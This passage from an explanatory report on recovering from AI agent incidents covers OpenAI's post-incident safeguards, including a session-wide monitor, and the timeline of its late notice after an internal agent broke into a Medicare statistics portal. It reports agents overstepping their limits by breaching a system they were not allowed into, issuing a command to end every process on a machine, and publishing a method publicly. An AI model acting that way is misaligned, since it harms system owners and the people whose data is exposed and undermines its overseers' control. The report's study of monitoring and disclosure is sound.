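2. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks.
3. It built a monitor that examines the whole course of a session, rather than one action at a time, and can pause it and alert the user.
4. It gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing.
5. It replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place.
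6. It restored limited access and kept monitoring.

In the replays, the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no counts and notes that the model may not behave the same way twice. One of the low-severity misses was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on a machine, but it timed out before it ran. A deployer would be wiser to rate such a near miss by the harm it could have caused.

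OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after the model's return. That is encouraging, but the evidence covers only this deployment, not tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

The recovery restored the service but couldn't withdraw what the model had published. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other contestants had already read it, and a series of record-setting entries used its method. This disclosure was harmless and even useful, but closing the post would have been just as ineffective if it had contained customers' addresses.

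### Late notice of the Medicare portal breach

When an agent damages somebody else's system, the operator can't recover it alone and has to tell the owner. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes documents tabled in the Australian parliament that show how long the notice took.

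| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public reports security problems |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
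| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

The portal stayed open for 88 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the incident and at least 29 more to report it by email. Services Australia then took five days to act. Better monitoring could have shortened the first period, but OpenAI chose to take the 29 days, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*).

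OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. But anyone else could have used the same flaw while it stayed open. Services Australia could not have begun its own recovery before OpenAI's email about the breach. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without that email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

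Kwon apologised and told the hearing that it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)). OpenAI now notifies affected organisations before it fully understands an incident. It had reported a later breach, in New South Wales, within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Some early reports will turn out to be false alarms, but early notice lets the recipient start preserving its logs.

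Governments are beginning to set reporting deadlines. The EU AI Act gives suppliers of general-purpose models with systemic risk 15 days to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and two days for the most severe (Fortune, 2026). A 15-day limit starting on 12 August would have required notice by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. In September 2026, no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. In November, Australia's government said it would make reporting mandatory through legislation planned for 2027 (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

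The retailer can prepare for this without waiting for a law. C's recovery plan should name a person to call at the payment provider and one at the courier company, and state who will write to customers. An email to a general inbox could go unread all weekend while the outbox keeps sending payments.

### Where recovery comes too late

A deployer with a good recovery path may be tempted to give an agent too much freedom. The six agencies advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature, but they still want a person to approve high-impact actions beforehand. They list the deletion of critical records among the cases that need a checkpoint, even though a backup might exist.

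Compensation is an uncertain remedy because it depends on the other party's cooperation. Suppose the retailer asks the recipients of the 60 wrong refunds to return the money, and half do. At five minutes of staff time per request, the effort costs $100 and recovers $1,800, so the retailer still loses $1,900. If the recipients are thieves, the retailer will recover almost nothing.

For some harms, no compensation restores what a person has lost. A patient may die before anyone can correct a chatbot's dangerous medical advice or an agent's dangerous change to her prescription. A woman who has moved to escape a violent partner can't get her privacy back if an agent sends him her new address. Someone whose password leaks can change it to limit further access to the account, but this woman might have to move again.

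The retailer can therefore let C correct order records, which snapshots can restore, and pay small refunds, some of which it can afford to lose. It should give C no way to retrieve one customer's address for another customer, however good its logs and backups are.
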